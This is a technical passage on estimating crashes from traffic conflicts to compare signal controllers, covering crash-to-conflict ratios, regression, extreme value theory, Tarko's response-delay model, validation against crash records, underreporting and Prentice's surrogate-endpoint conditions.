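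The safest course is to fix the measure, threshold, minimum speed and conflict types in writing before the new controller starts running. The evaluator can choose the threshold using video of the old controller or of other junctions, as long as the same threshold then applies to both controllers. Results at other thresholds are still worth publishing, but if another threshold looks better only in hindsight, the evaluator should test it on new video before relying on it.

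## Turning conflicts into an estimate of crashes

When two controllers' curves cross, an evaluator can't rank the controllers without knowing how likely each kind of conflict is to become a crash. The evaluator can estimate this by borrowing a fixed ratio of crashes to conflicts from an earlier study, fitting a regression to crash records from many junctions, or using extreme value theory to extrapolate from the closest near misses, which requires no crash records.

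### A fixed ratio

The simplest conversion, which Ezra Hauer proposed in 1982, is

expected crashes = number of conflicts × crash-to-conflict ratio

The evaluator counts the conflicts and multiplies by a ratio of crashes to conflicts, taken from a study that recorded both. According to Davis and colleagues, early users of the Swedish technique reported ratios on the order of 1 in 100,000. At that ratio, a junction with 100,000 serious conflicts a year would have about one crash, though the ratio is rough enough that it could also have three.

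The main American source of ratios is the Federal Highway Administration's *Relationships Between Traffic Conflicts and Accidents* (1985). Observers watched 46 junctions around Kansas City for four days each, and the researchers compared the conflicts with three years of police records. They calculated a separate ratio for each of several collision types at four classes of junction, two of them signalised. The ratios apply only to weekday daytime traffic on dry roads, and the study left out conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists.

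A crash-to-conflict ratio is valid only for the definition of a conflict used to calculate it. The Kansas City observers counted unusual manoeuvres that forced someone else to react, so their ratios can't be applied to a camera's count of events with a TTC below 1.5 seconds. A ratio based on police records is also too low if those records are incomplete, and if police recorded half the crashes, it is half what it should be.

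If every type of conflict is given the same ratio of crashes to conflicts, the ratio cancels out of the percentage difference between two controllers. Using a separate ratio for each type can change which controller appears safer. Suppose one in 100,000 rear-end conflicts and one in 10,000 crossing conflicts become crashes. If a new controller cuts rear-end conflicts from 100,000 to 70,000 a year but raises crossing conflicts from 10,000 to 14,000, total conflicts fall by 24% while expected crashes rise from 2.0 to 2.1 a year.

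Even within one type of conflict, the chance of a crash varies widely. Davis and colleagues describe five pairs of cars on a Minnesota freeway in which the driver behind braked in time. They calculated the chance of a crash if that driver had instead braked as people did in surprise-braking tests. It was practically zero for three pairs, 0.4% for the fourth and 13.8% for the fifth. The average, 2.8%, is not close to the figure for any of the pairs. If a controller changes the proportion of encounters like the fifth, the old ratio of crashes to conflicts no longer applies.

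### Regression across junctions

Regression estimates the relationship from a group of junctions that have both conflict counts and crash records. A common form is

expected crashes = A × conflicts^b

The analyst fits A and b, often adding traffic volume to the model. If b is 1, crashes are proportional to conflicts. If b is 0.5, a junction with four times as many conflicts has only twice as many crashes, and a 20% cut in conflicts predicts an 11% cut in crashes. The analyst usually models crash counts as Poisson or negative binomial. The negative binomial allows for extra variation between junctions, as the overdispersion parameter does in Empirical Bayes.

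Songchitruksa and Tarko, in *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, fitted such models for Indiana's transport department. They compared short post-encroachment times (PETs) recorded over eight hours at each signalised junction with four years of right-angle crashes, and found a significant relationship. They timed the encounters by hand because video software wasn't yet accurate enough.

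Fitting the regression requires the same incomplete crash records that led the evaluator to count conflicts. If police miss the same share of crashes at every junction, A comes out too low but b is unaffected. If they record a larger share at junctions with many conflicts, b comes out too high. Counting conflicts for only a few hours tends to make b too low, because random error in the counts flattens the fitted relationship. Because b is estimated from differences between junctions, it also may not describe how crashes change with conflicts at one junction when its signals change.

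### Extreme value theory

Safety researchers use extreme value theory to estimate the chance of a crash from near misses, just as hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a flood worse than any on record. The analyst first reverses the sign of TTC, so that 1.5 seconds becomes −1.5 and a crash is a value of zero or more. The analyst then picks out the extreme values in one of two ways.

With block maxima, the analyst divides the video into equal blocks, such as hours, and keeps only the closest encounter in each. These values should roughly follow the generalised extreme value distribution:

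probability that the block's highest value is at most z = exp(−[1 + shape × (z − location) / scale]^(−1/shape))

The location is roughly the typical closest encounter in a block, and the scale is how much the closest encounter varies between blocks. The shape describes how quickly the tail thins out. The crash probability per block is 1 minus the value of this formula at z = 0. Multiplying that probability by the number of blocks in a year gives the expected number of crashes per year, provided that the filmed hours are typical of the rest of the year.

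With threshold exceedances, the analyst keeps every event closer than a strict threshold. The amounts by which these events pass the threshold should follow the generalised Pareto distribution:

probability of passing the threshold by more than y = [1 + shape × y / scale]^(−1/shape)

For a crash, y is the distance from the threshold to zero, which is 0.5 for a TTC threshold of 0.5 seconds. This gives the probability that an exceedance is a crash, which the analyst multiplies by the number of exceedances to estimate crashes. The exceedance method uses more of the data than the block maxima method. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* (2014) compared the two on 4,189 lane changes, with about three hours of observation per road segment, and found the exceedance method more accurate and reliable.

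To keep the extreme events independent, analysts usually count only the closest conflict when one driver brakes hard and three more brake behind.

The final multiplication can go wrong. Arun, Haque and colleagues (2022), in *How many are enough*, filmed rear-end conflicts at three signalised junctions in Brisbane. Their fitted values for a version of TTC that allows for acceleration imply a crash probability of about 0.0162 per exceedance. They had 1,206 exceedances, which would mean nearly 20 crashes during a few days of filming. But their formula leaves out the number of exceedances. Their estimate of 5.9 crashes a year equals 0.0162 × 365, as if the probability applied to a whole day. They also chose the final thresholds partly by looking at the crash estimates, so it is only weak evidence for the method that the estimate is close to the recorded 6.2.

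Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) give the same formula in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*. They simulated only the weekday morning peak at five junctions in Leeds, then scaled the result to all 8,760 hours of the year.

### How one fitted number can decide the answer

Suppose an analyst uses one-hour blocks and finds a location of −1.5 and a scale of 0.3, which means the closest encounter in a typical hour has a TTC of about 1.5 seconds. With a shape of −0.1, the square bracket is 1 − 0.1 × 1.5 / 0.3 = 0.5. Raising that to the power of 10 gives 0.00098, or about one crash per 1,000 hours. A shape of 0 needs a limiting form of the formula, in which the bracketed term becomes e^(−1.5/0.3). The table shows the results for 3,000 hours of traffic a year.

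| Shape | Crashes per block | Crashes per year | TTC reached in 1 block in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0067 | 20 | 0.12 s |
| −0.1 | 0.0010 | 2.9 | 0.39 s |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 s |

A negative shape gives the tail an end point, at location − scale / shape. For a shape of −0.2, the end point is −1.5 + 1.5 = 0, so the model gives a crash zero probability. Encounters may well have a physical limit on how close they can get, but it is not plausible that this limit falls just short of contact.

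Real data rarely give an estimate of the shape precise enough to choose between these rows. In Brisbane, even with 1,206 exceedances, the standard error of the shape was 0.034, which gives a 95% interval about 0.13 wide. In the example above, changing the shape from 0 to −0.13 cuts the crash estimate by a factor of more than 20.

The Leeds results show the same sensitivity. At one junction, Liu and colleagues fitted a model to each of five simulated hours and averaged the estimates, which gave 1.79 crashes a year. When they combined the five hours before fitting, the estimate was 0.01. At another junction, the combined data gave a threshold of −1.5, a scale of 0.42 and a shape of −0.33. With these values, the tail ends at a TTC of about 0.23 seconds. A crash corresponds to a TTC of zero, so the estimate was zero crashes.

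The estimate also depends on the choice of distribution. In *A Hybrid Extreme Value Theory Framework for Adaptive Pedestrian Crash Risk Estimation*, Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues used four hours of video from a signalised crosswalk in Athens to estimate crashes per year. They got 1.90 with block maxima, 0.57 with exceedances and 0.17 with a more flexible tail model. Only 54 events had passed the threshold.

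Unlike a constant reporting rate, these errors don't cancel when comparing two controllers. Suppose the new controller moves the location from −1.5 to −1.6, making the closest encounters 0.1 seconds less close. Expected crashes fall by 28% if the shape is 0 and by 50% if it is −0.1. If the shape is −0.2, the model predicts no crashes under either controller, so it can't be used to compare them.

Measurement errors grow in the same way. If software makes every TTC 0.3 seconds too short, about the size of the errors in the Kansas test, the location becomes −1.2 and the crash estimate at a shape of −0.1 rises sixfold. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier review which found that research on surrogate measures mostly takes the underlying trajectories as given. An interval that accounts only for uncertainty in fitting the curve will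 therefore be too narrow.

A partial remedy is to report a return level, the value that the closest encounter should pass once in a given number of blocks. The last column of the table gives return levels for 100 blocks. They vary much less than the crash estimates because they require less extrapolation, and the 2014 freeway comparison recommended them for this reason. But a return level is not a number of crashes, so it can't show whether a junction meets a limit such as one injury crash every two years.

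More video makes the estimate more precise. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, estimated by simulation that three to six weeks of observation would give intervals about as narrow as those from four years of crash counts. That would fit easily between retrainings six months apart. However, four years of right-angle crashes at one junction is a low standard of precision, and the calculation assumes that the model is right.

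*Extreme Value Analysis*, a chapter published by the National Academies, shows how far the extrapolation can stretch. It measures, in seconds, how close the driver came to crossing the edge of the road on each of 117 trips along a stretch of Michigan freeway. The fitted curve reaches zero, the point at which a vehicle leaves the road, at about one trip in 2 million. With 65,755 vehicles a day, that means one vehicle leaves the road about every 30 days. The estimate is plausible, but the event is about 17,000 times rarer than one expected to occur once in 117 trips.

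### Adding more information to the model

Traffic varies during the day, so analysts often let the location or scale depend on other variables, called covariates. For example:

location = a + b × traffic volume + c × new controller

The last variable is 0 before the switch and 1 after it, so c measures how much the controller changes the closest encounters. *Using extreme value theory to evaluate the leading pedestrian interval road safety intervention* (2023) applies this idea to signals that give pedestrians a head start over turning traffic. Its model of PET includes a treatment effect and allows each extreme to depend on the one before.

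Anyone evaluating a learned controller has to choose covariates carefully. If the controller reduces conflicts by shortening queues, a model that holds queue length constant will remove that benefit from c. Using signal cycles as blocks can also mislead. If the controller cuts the crash probability per cycle by 20% but raises the number of cycles from 40 to 60 an hour, crashes per hour rise by 20%.

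Bayesian pooling deals with short observation periods by fitting several junctions together. The model assumes that their parameters come from a common distribution, so the estimates for a junction with few extreme events also draw on data from the others. Yue, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold approach*, did this for three signalised junctions in Surrey, British Columbia. They also estimated the threshold between ordinary and extreme conflicts as part of the model, using one distribution for ordinary conflicts and a generalised Pareto tail for extreme ones. This avoids setting the threshold by judgement but adds an assumption about the distribution of ordinary conflicts. Pooling can also hide a controller's effect. If one junction has the new controller and nine have the old one, the model pulls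 the estimates for the new controller's junction towards those for the rest unless it includes a separate controller term.

Bivariate models use two measures and a function called a copula, which describes how the measures' extreme values are related. A crash occurs in the model if either measure passes its limit, such as a TTC of zero or a required deceleration of more than 8.5 m/s², which Arun and colleagues took as the maximum a vehicle can achieve. The table shows their 95% intervals for yearly rear-end crashes. The scaling problem described above affects the estimates, but the interval widths still show how much each measure contributes.

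| Measures | Interval for crashes per year |
| --- | --- |
| TTC allowing for acceleration | 1.6–12.5 |
| Deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) | 4.3–8.3 |
| Share of stopping distance available | 0–32.4 |
| TTC and DRAC | 4.3–8.6 |
| TTC and share of stopping distance | 0.7–21.8 |

Adding DRAC to TTC helped a lot, but DRAC alone did just as well. Adding the stopping-distance measure to TTC widened the interval. A second measure also requires extrapolating another tail.

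To estimate severe crashes, analysts combine closeness with Delta-V and model the probability that an encounter is both a crash and above a chosen Delta-V. Arun and colleagues used 16 m/s as the boundary for serious injury to vehicle occupants. Two equally heavy cars reach that boundary at a closing speed of about 115 km/h, so a city junction will produce few such events unless a lorry is involved. Using DRAC and Delta-V, Arun and colleagues estimated 0.40 severe crashes a year, with an interval from 0.03 to 1.37. A pedestrian can die at a much lower speed, so pedestrian conflicts need their own boundary.

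### Tarko's response-delay model

Andrew Tarko, an engineer at Purdue University, treats each conflict as the result of some failure and starts from the driver's delay in reacting. The delay begins when the TTC falls below an acceptable threshold and ends when the driver starts evasive action. If the delay lasts as long as the threshold, the vehicles collide.

Tarko (2018), in *Estimating the expected number of crashes with traffic conflicts and the Lomax Distribution*, argues that when a driver is at first unaware of the hazard, these delays follow the Lomax distribution:

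probability of a delay longer than x = (1 + θx)^(−k)

The data usually can't determine both θ and k, so Tarko sets θ to 1 / threshold. At the moment of collision, θx is then 1 and the formula becomes very simple:

expected crashes = number of conflicts × 2^(−k)

If none of the events was a crash, the estimate of k is the number of conflicts divided by the sum of ln(1 + delay / threshold) over all of them. When the average of that logarithm is 0.1, k is 10 and about one conflict in 1,000 becomes a crash. Slightly slower reactions that raise the average to 0.125 reduce k to 8 and quadruple the estimated risk to one in 256.

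In *Estimating the Conflict-crash Relationship*, Tarko (2022) applied the method to rear-end events from a large American study of everyday driving. For men aged 16 to 24, k was 6.96, which gave an estimate of 0.42 crashes from 52 conflicts. For women aged 45 to 64, k was 10.80, which gave an estimate of 0.026 crashes from 47 conflicts.

The Lomax distribution is a generalised Pareto distribution with a shape of 1/k, which is always positive. Using it therefore assumes that crashes are possible, whatever the data. The estimates are also imprecise. In simulations with 100 conflicts, 90% of estimates fell between about 0.15 and 1.01 expected crashes through chance alone, and changing the assumed θ within a reasonable range moved the estimate between 0.30 and 0.71. Tarko considers the simple version acceptable for engineers who need a quick assessment, but errors this large would hide a 10%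 difference between two signal controllers.

### Are crashes extreme near misses?

Extreme value theory works only if crashes are the most extreme outcomes of the same process that produces near misses. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) lists as an advantage that the theory needs no fixed ratio of crashes to conflicts, but states that the process must be smooth enough to extrapolate.

Many crashes seem to break this rule. A driver who is reading a message may never brake, whereas most near misses involve someone who noticed the danger and reacted. Suppose a junction has one crash a year among drivers who react late and three among drivers who never react. A new controller halves both close encounters and crashes among drivers who react, but has no effect on the others. Extrapolating from the close encounters would predict a 50% drop in crashes, but the total would fall only from 4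 to 3.5 a year, or 12.5%.

Some evidence supports this objection. Davis and colleagues describe a 1996 attempt to fit extreme value distributions to following distance, TTC and available reaction time in instrumented cars. All three fitted curves gave crashes a probability of zero, and the researchers warned that crashes and normal driving might come from different populations. Jonasson and Rootzén (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, applied extreme value methods to data from an American study that recorded 100 cars. They found a "severe discrepancy" between near-crashes and crashes in which the recorded car struck the one ahead. However, they concluded that it was the crashes in that data set that had little relevance to improving safety.

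Tarko responds that inattention comes in degrees. A driver who looks up after half a second has a near miss, one who looks up after two seconds has a crash, and a single distribution of delays can cover both. This is reasonable for glances away from the road but harder to accept for sleeping drivers, because there may be no near misses in which they woke up just in time.

Crash reconstructions also show that some drivers who collide do react. In three freeway rear-end crashes that Davis and colleagues discuss, the drivers who collided had generally braked much harder than those who stopped in time, but still not hard enough. Three crashes are too few to estimate how common this is.

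A 250,000 km field test gives more direct support. In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017) found that their estimates for rear-end collisions were reasonable compared with crash statistics. But agreement on an overall rate doesn't show that the method would detect a change in the mix of attentive and inattentive drivers.

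The objection is weaker for right-angle encounters measured by PET. If a driver runs a red light without noticing it and crosses a second ahead of another car, PET records a near miss even though nobody reacted. Whether the two cars collide depends mostly on when each happens to arrive, so near misses and crashes plausibly come from the same process. An evaluator has much less reason to assume this for rear-end encounters, where a near miss usually means somebody braked.

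## How well conflicts have matched recorded crashes

Any estimate of crashes from conflicts needs checking against real crashes, even when the method behind it used no crash records. Researchers have run such checks since the 1970s, with mixed results. *Traffic Conflict Analysis, a Road Safety Research Technique* (Oppe, 1977) reviewed the early studies and found no substantial relationship between conflicts and crashes, though results were better when researchers counted only serious conflicts. Oppe also thought traffic volume probably played an important part.

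### The federal test of 83 junctions

The Federal Highway Administration tested its conflict-finding software, SSAM, on 83 four-armed signalised junctions in British Columbia. The researchers modelled each junction in a traffic simulator, ran the morning peak hour five times and counted conflicts with a time-to-collision (TTC) of up to 1.5 seconds. They compared the counts with at least three years of claims from the province's insurance corporation, keeping only crashes between vehicles. The claims averaged 38.2 crashes a year per junction.

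The main test used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers also ranked the junctions by average daily traffic, as a benchmark.

| Test | Simulated conflicts | Daily traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank correlation, all crashes | 0.463 | 0.788 |
| Rank correlation, rear-end crashes | 0.473 | 0.798 |
| Rank correlation, lane-change crashes | 0.469 | 0.712 |
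| Rank correlation, crossing crashes | Too few conflicts | 0.499 |
| R² of the crash model | 0.41 | 0.68 |

This R², a version for count data, is roughly the share of the non-random differences in crashes between junctions that a model explains. At these 83 junctions, a model based on traffic volume reached 0.68, so it predicted crashes better than the simulation, which reached 0.41. The agency points out that 0.41 is in line with earlier volume-based models, which reached 0.25 to 0.41 at other American junctions.

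The comparison may somewhat understate how well conflicts match claims, because the simulation covered one morning hour and the claims covered the whole day. Daily traffic was 20 times the peak-hour figure at some junctions and 51 times at others. Scaling the conflicts to daily traffic gave higher correlations, but the researchers considered the scaling questionable and left those results out.

The simulation also produced the wrong mix of conflicts:

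| Type | Conflicts per hour | Share of conflicts | Crashes per year | Share of crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crossing | 0.1 | 0.2% | 7.6 | 19.9% |
| Rear-end | 53.1 | 94.2% | 25.8 | 67.5% |
| Lane-change | 3.1 | 5.6% | 4.8 | 12.5% |

The researchers had adjusted the simulated drivers' yielding rules to stop them driving through one another, which may also have removed crossing conflicts. They also discarded events with a post-encroachment time (PET) above 5 seconds, which may have excluded cases where a turning driver braked, gave up and waited. Whatever the reason, the test provides almost no evidence about right-angle and left-turn crashes, which signals exist largely to prevent.

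The agency's summary of the test gives about 20,000 conflicts per crash. The published averages give only about 13,000, even assuming the peak-hour conflict rate continued day and night. Under the same assumption, there were about 18,000 rear-end conflicts per rear-end crash but only about 100 crossing conflicts per crossing crash.

### How much of the match is traffic volume

Busy junctions have more conflicts and more crashes, so the two will be correlated even if conflicts only reflect how busy a junction is. In the federal test, traffic volume alone could produce the 0.463 correlation between conflicts and crashes if conflicts and daily traffic had a correlation of about 0.59 (0.463 divided by 0.788, the correlation between daily traffic and crashes). That is plausible, since peak-hour volume explained about 75% of the variation in simulated conflicts.

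The researchers predicted each junction's crashes and conflicts from its traffic, then looked for junctions with significantly more than predicted. They found 20 with excess crashes and 12 with excess conflicts. Only one junction was on both lists, fewer than the three or so expected by chance. When they ranked the junctions by excess crashes and by excess conflicts, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.001 using one measure of excess and 0.033 using the other. For rear-end events, both correlations were slightly negative.

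With 83 junctions, a true correlation of about 0.2 could still produce a result near zero. The researchers also warned that their two prediction models curve in opposite directions, which could distort the rankings. In addition, the simulated conflicts varied little between junctions after accounting for traffic volume. The published model parameters imply remaining differences of about 16% for conflicts and 39% for crashes. The simulation may have left out whatever made some junctions more dangerous than others with the same traffic.

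The result after adjusting for traffic volume matters most when choosing between two signal controllers. Both would handle roughly the same traffic at a given junction, so they would look equally safe if judged by volume alone. A surrogate is useful only if it detects differences that volume doesn't explain.

If extra traffic causes crashes by causing conflicts, adjusting for volume removes part of the real relationship between conflicts and crashes. But comparing junctions with different traffic volumes can't show whether a surrogate measures danger or mostly reflects the number of cars.

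Conflicts counted by observers in the field have sometimes matched crashes better than those from the simulation. *The development of the Traffic Conflicts Technique* describes a study of T-junctions that found a rank correlation of 0.79 between conflicts per vehicle and crashes per vehicle. However, the study seems to have covered only eight junctions, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.96. Dividing both counts by the same traffic figure can also create a correlation by itself if that figure contains errors.

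Larger data sets give more precise but still inconsistent results. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) compared hard braking, detected through Google's Android Auto, with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 166,000 road segments in California and Virginia. After they adjusted for traffic volume, road type and layout, segments with more hard braking per mile had significantly more crashes in both states, but the association was much stronger in Virginia (coefficient 0.23) than in California (0.02). If the model uses natural logarithms, doubling the braking rate corresponds to 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California.

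The study covered so many segments that even the tiny Californian relationship was statistically significant. Li and colleagues suggest that differences in traffic, roads and driving behaviour may explain the gap between the states. Their braking data came from a single recent month, so the study could detect only lasting features of a road, such as a short merge between two ramps. It didn't test whether braking and crashes change together when someone retimes a signal.

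### Judging a surrogate by its accuracy

A low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that a surrogate is poor. Hauer and Garder (1986), in *Research into the Validity of the Traffic Conflicts Technique*, proposed a definition of validity and a statistical way to measure it. They argued that a surrogate should be judged by how accurately it estimates a site's expected crashes, rather than by its correlation with noisy crash counts. Laureshyn and Várhelyi similarly describe the recorded number of crashes as only an indirect measure of safety, because it varies by chance around the expected number.

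The effect of this noise is easy to calculate. Suppose a surrogate measures every junction's expected crashes perfectly. Its correlation with the actual counts can then be no higher than about

√(V / (V + M))

where M is the average count and V is the variance of the expected numbers across junctions. If junctions average 10 crashes and their expected numbers have a standard deviation of 5, the limit is √(25 / 35), or 0.85. If they average 2 crashes with a standard deviation of 1, it is 0.58. A perfect surrogate would look mediocre in the second case.

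However, noise can't explain the federal result. An average junction there had at least 115 claims over the study period, so chance would typically change its count by about 9%. Expected counts varied far more between junctions, by roughly 70% of their average, so the limit is about 0.99.

After fitting, the federal conflict model estimated a junction's expected crashes with a typical error of about 53%, and the federal volume model with about 39%. A crash count of N has a typical relative error of 1/√N, so the conflict model was about as informative as a count of 3.5 crashes and the volume model as a count of 6.6. At 38 claims a year, crash records would reach those counts in about five and nine weeks.

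SWOV, the Dutch road safety research institute, asked in the 1970s whether many conflicts or a few crashes would better predict future crashes. The answer depends on how many crashes a site has. An average Virginia junction, with 2.2 recorded injury crashes a year, takes about 19 months to accumulate 3.5 crashes. A conflict model of the same accuracy would therefore be more useful there than in British Columbia. This assumes the model works equally well for injury crashes at new junctions, which the federal researchers didn't test. They fitted the model and measured its accuracy on the same 83 junctions.

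### Extreme value estimates against crash counts

Extreme value methods estimate the number of crashes, so researchers can compare that number with crash records as well as check how junctions rank. Songchitruksa and Tarko did this for right-angle crashes, which the federal simulation largely missed. They observed 12 signalised junctions for eight hours each, and at seven of them the estimate fell within the confidence interval around the historical crash count.

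If the intervals were 95% intervals and the estimates were exact, about 11 of the 12 should have passed. Songchitruksa and Tarko blame the short observation period, which made their estimates very uncertain. Passing was also easy at junctions with few crashes. For example, a count of four has a 95% interval from about 1 to 10, so estimates of two and nine would both pass.

Later studies at signalised junctions have combined several measures. Arun and colleagues cite two studies in which models with three measures predicted crashes more accurately than models with two. In their own Brisbane data, adding measures didn't reliably improve the predictions.

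Crash records can also make a method look better than it is when researchers use them to choose between models. *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections* (2025) compared seven versions of an extreme value model at nine sites with 36 recorded pedestrian crashes in five years. The estimates were 0, 26, 41, 79, 137, 566 and 698. The researchers preferred the model that gave 41 because it was closest to the record. But a count of 36 has a 95% interval from about 25 to 50, so the record doesn't clearly rule out the model that gave 26. With the usual crash-risk formula instead of the researchers' own, the preferred model gave an estimate of 388,392.

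The method also includes a confidence setting that the researchers chose themselves and advise others to recalibrate for new sites. The match shows that at least one combination of model and setting can reproduce the crash record. Testing whether that combination predicts crashes would require applying it to other junctions without changing either part.

*Simulating the Unseen* (2025), a position paper on crash prediction, concludes that surrogate measures are reliable for ranking relative severity but unreliable for estimating absolute risk. The pedestrian estimates support the conclusion about absolute risk. The conclusion about ranking is harder to accept for junctions, given the federal test's results after adjustment for volume.

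### Near-crashes in instrumented cars

Naturalistic driving studies put cameras and sensors in ordinary people's cars to record all their driving, including minor bumps that nobody reports. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) analysed 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes from an American study of 100 cars in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*. A near-crash was an event that required a rapid evasive manoeuvre close to the vehicle's limits.

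One study set two conditions for a good surrogate: near-crashes and crashes should have similar causes, and their frequencies should rise and fall together. Drivers with more near-crashes did have more crashes, and each additional near-crash was associated with a 23% higher expected number of crashes. But the ratio of crashes to near-crashes changed significantly with traffic density, road alignment and road surface condition. Using a single ratio would therefore produce different errors in light and heavy traffic, which is a problem when evaluating signals because a controller can change how densely vehicles bunch together.

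Guo and colleagues also estimated how much various factors raise a driver's risk, using crashes alone and then crashes and near-crashes combined. The combined estimates were more precise but always lower. They consider this bias tolerable because any factor that still looks dangerous is probably at least as dangerous as estimated.

The same bias would be a problem when testing whether a new controller is no more than 10% worse than the old one. Suppose the new controller raises crashes by 15% and near-crashes by only 5%. With 11 near-crashes for each crash, as in the 100-car data, the combined total rises by about 6%, so the controller appears to be within the 10% limit.

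Ronald Knipling, a truck safety researcher, rejects using mixed collections of near-crashes to study serious crashes. He points out in *Naturalistic Driving Events* that only 12 of the 69 crashes in the 100-car study were reported to the police and only five caused injuries. The near-crashes didn't closely resemble even these mostly minor crashes. The distributions of crashes and near-crashes had a correlation of only 0.18 across 54 precipitating factors, such as another vehicle crossing the driver's path, and 0.44 across types of conflict. Single-vehicle events made up 54% of the crashes but 8% of the near-crashes.

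The distributions did match closely for weather, with a correlation of 0.99. But most driving happens in ordinary weather, so almost any two kinds of driving event would match on weather. Shared exposure can inflate agreement here, much as traffic volume does at junctions.

Guo and colleagues disagree with Knipling most about drivers who don't react. Drivers reacted in 95% of near-crashes but only 66% of crashes. When the threat was a vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in 5 of 14 crashes. Guo and colleagues treat the reaction as part of what determines whether a dangerous situation ends in a crash, rather than as a cause of the danger. They also found no contributing factor that appeared only in crashes. Knipling replies that failing to react, for example because of sleep or inattention, is one of the main causes of crashes.

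Part of the gap comes from how near-crashes are defined, since an event without an evasive manoeuvre can hardly qualify as one. Jonasson and Rootzen warn more generally that the way researchers select near-crashes can cause severe bias.

There is less disagreement when the comparison is limited to a specific type of crash. Knipling accepts that researchers could compare hard braking with forward collisions in traffic, and suggests weighting near-crashes until their characteristics match those of the target crashes. Guo and colleagues also say that near-crashes can't substitute for crashes in every setting. Most of the single-vehicle crashes that make the crash and near-crash distributions differ would have little to do with signal timing.

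More recent work has tried to separate serious near-crashes from mild ones. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), a report for the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence, rated the severity of 2,000 near-crashes from a larger American driving study and compared them with crashes and normal driving. It concluded that near-crashes can inform safety models for high- and moderate-severity events, but that their use for extreme crashes needs more work. This fits Oppe's finding about serious conflicts, though it leaves the most harmful crashes as the least certain case.

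### Testing a surrogate against incomplete records

Instrumented cars record crashes whether or not anyone calls the police, but most tests at junctions compare conflicts with the same incomplete police records that conflicts are supposed to replace. A poor match may therefore be due to crashes missing from the records, and a good match may occur because the surrogate misses the same crashes.

Incomplete reporting does the least harm when police record the same share of crashes at every junction. In the earlier example, with an average of 10 crashes and a standard deviation of 5, a perfect surrogate could reach a correlation of 0.85. If police record half the crashes at every junction, the limit drops to about 0.75, because random variation is larger relative to smaller counts. This makes the surrogate look slightly worse than it is, but it doesn't bias the comparison between junctions.

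If the reporting rate still averages 50% but instead varies between junctions, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points unrelated to how dangerous the junctions are, the limit drops to about 0.67. More years of records would reduce the chance variation but not the differences in reporting.

Reporting that depends on the type of crash can reverse the result of a test. Suppose police record 90% of vehicle-only crashes and 57% of crashes with pedestrians, roughly the Washington estimates. Three junctions have the following crashes over several years:

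| Junction | Vehicle-only crashes | Pedestrian crashes | True total | Recorded total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 | 0 | 40 | 36 |
| B | 28 | 16 | 44 | 34 |
| C | 16 | 32 | 48 | 33 |

Junction C has the most crashes and junction A the fewest, but the police records give the opposite order. Compared with those records, a surrogate that measured all crash risk correctly would appear to fail because it would rank the junctions C, B, A, while a camera system that couldn't detect pedestrians would appear to work because it would rank them A, B, C. A researcher who adjusted the accurate surrogate to match the police records better would be training it to ignore pedestrians.

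In the T-junction study with the correlation of 0.79, the researchers excluded rear-end conflicts because these were very common but led to few reported injury crashes. That is sensible if rear-end conflicts are less dangerous. But if people often don't report minor neck injuries from rear-end crashes, the exclusion partly fits the surrogate to gaps in the crash records.

Even a constant reporting rate can mislead when a study tests the number of crashes rather than the ranking. Suppose a method estimates six crashes a year at a junction, and police also record six. If the records contain only 47% of crashes, the US average for 2019, the estimate is less than half the true number, which is about 13. A method that correctly estimated 13 would seem too high by a factor of about two.

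The insurance claims in the federal test reduce some of these problems. They came from one insurer for the whole province, so differences in police attendance mattered less, and the Federal Highway Administration describes them as comprehensive. But drivers don't claim for every minor collision. The study also excluded pedestrians from both the simulation and the crash data, so it can't show whether conflicts predict pedestrian crashes.

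Researchers can look for this kind of bias by repeating the test with separate crash types and with different sources, such as police reports and hospital records. If the surrogate matches one source much better than another, the difference may come from what each source leaves out. Agreement with both is more convincing, but less so if they omit the same crashes. For example, both may omit a crash in which a pedestrian walks away with a minor injury.

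## When a change in conflicts predicts a change in crashes

Most tests of conflicts against crash records compare different junctions, but an evaluator choosing between two controllers needs to know how changing the signals affects crashes at the same junction. A measure can rank junctions correctly and still mispredict that effect.

Suppose every junction in a city has ten rear-end conflicts for each crossing conflict. Because that ratio is fixed, total conflicts rank the junctions perfectly by expected crashes, even if crossing conflicts cause most of the crashes. A controller that removes rear-end conflicts and adds crossing ones changes the ratio, so total conflicts are no longer a reliable guide to expected crashes.

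*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes this problem in medicine, where a measurement can predict which patients survive even though a treatment that improves the measurement doesn't improve survival by a corresponding amount. One reason is that the treatment may also affect survival directly, for example through toxic side effects.

### Prentice's conditions

In a clinical trial, a surrogate endpoint is a quantity researchers measure in place of the outcome they care about, such as death. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a strict definition, under which a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome.

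Two main conditions follow. The surrogate must predict the outcome, so periods with more conflicts must have a higher crash rate. And once the surrogate is known, the treatment must provide no further information about the outcome. For traffic signals, that means

crash rate given conflicts and controller = crash rate given conflicts alone

If two controllers produce the same conflicts but different crash rates, the second condition fails. Prentice also has to exclude cases in which a treatment's effects on the surrogate cancel out exactly and leave the average risk unchanged.

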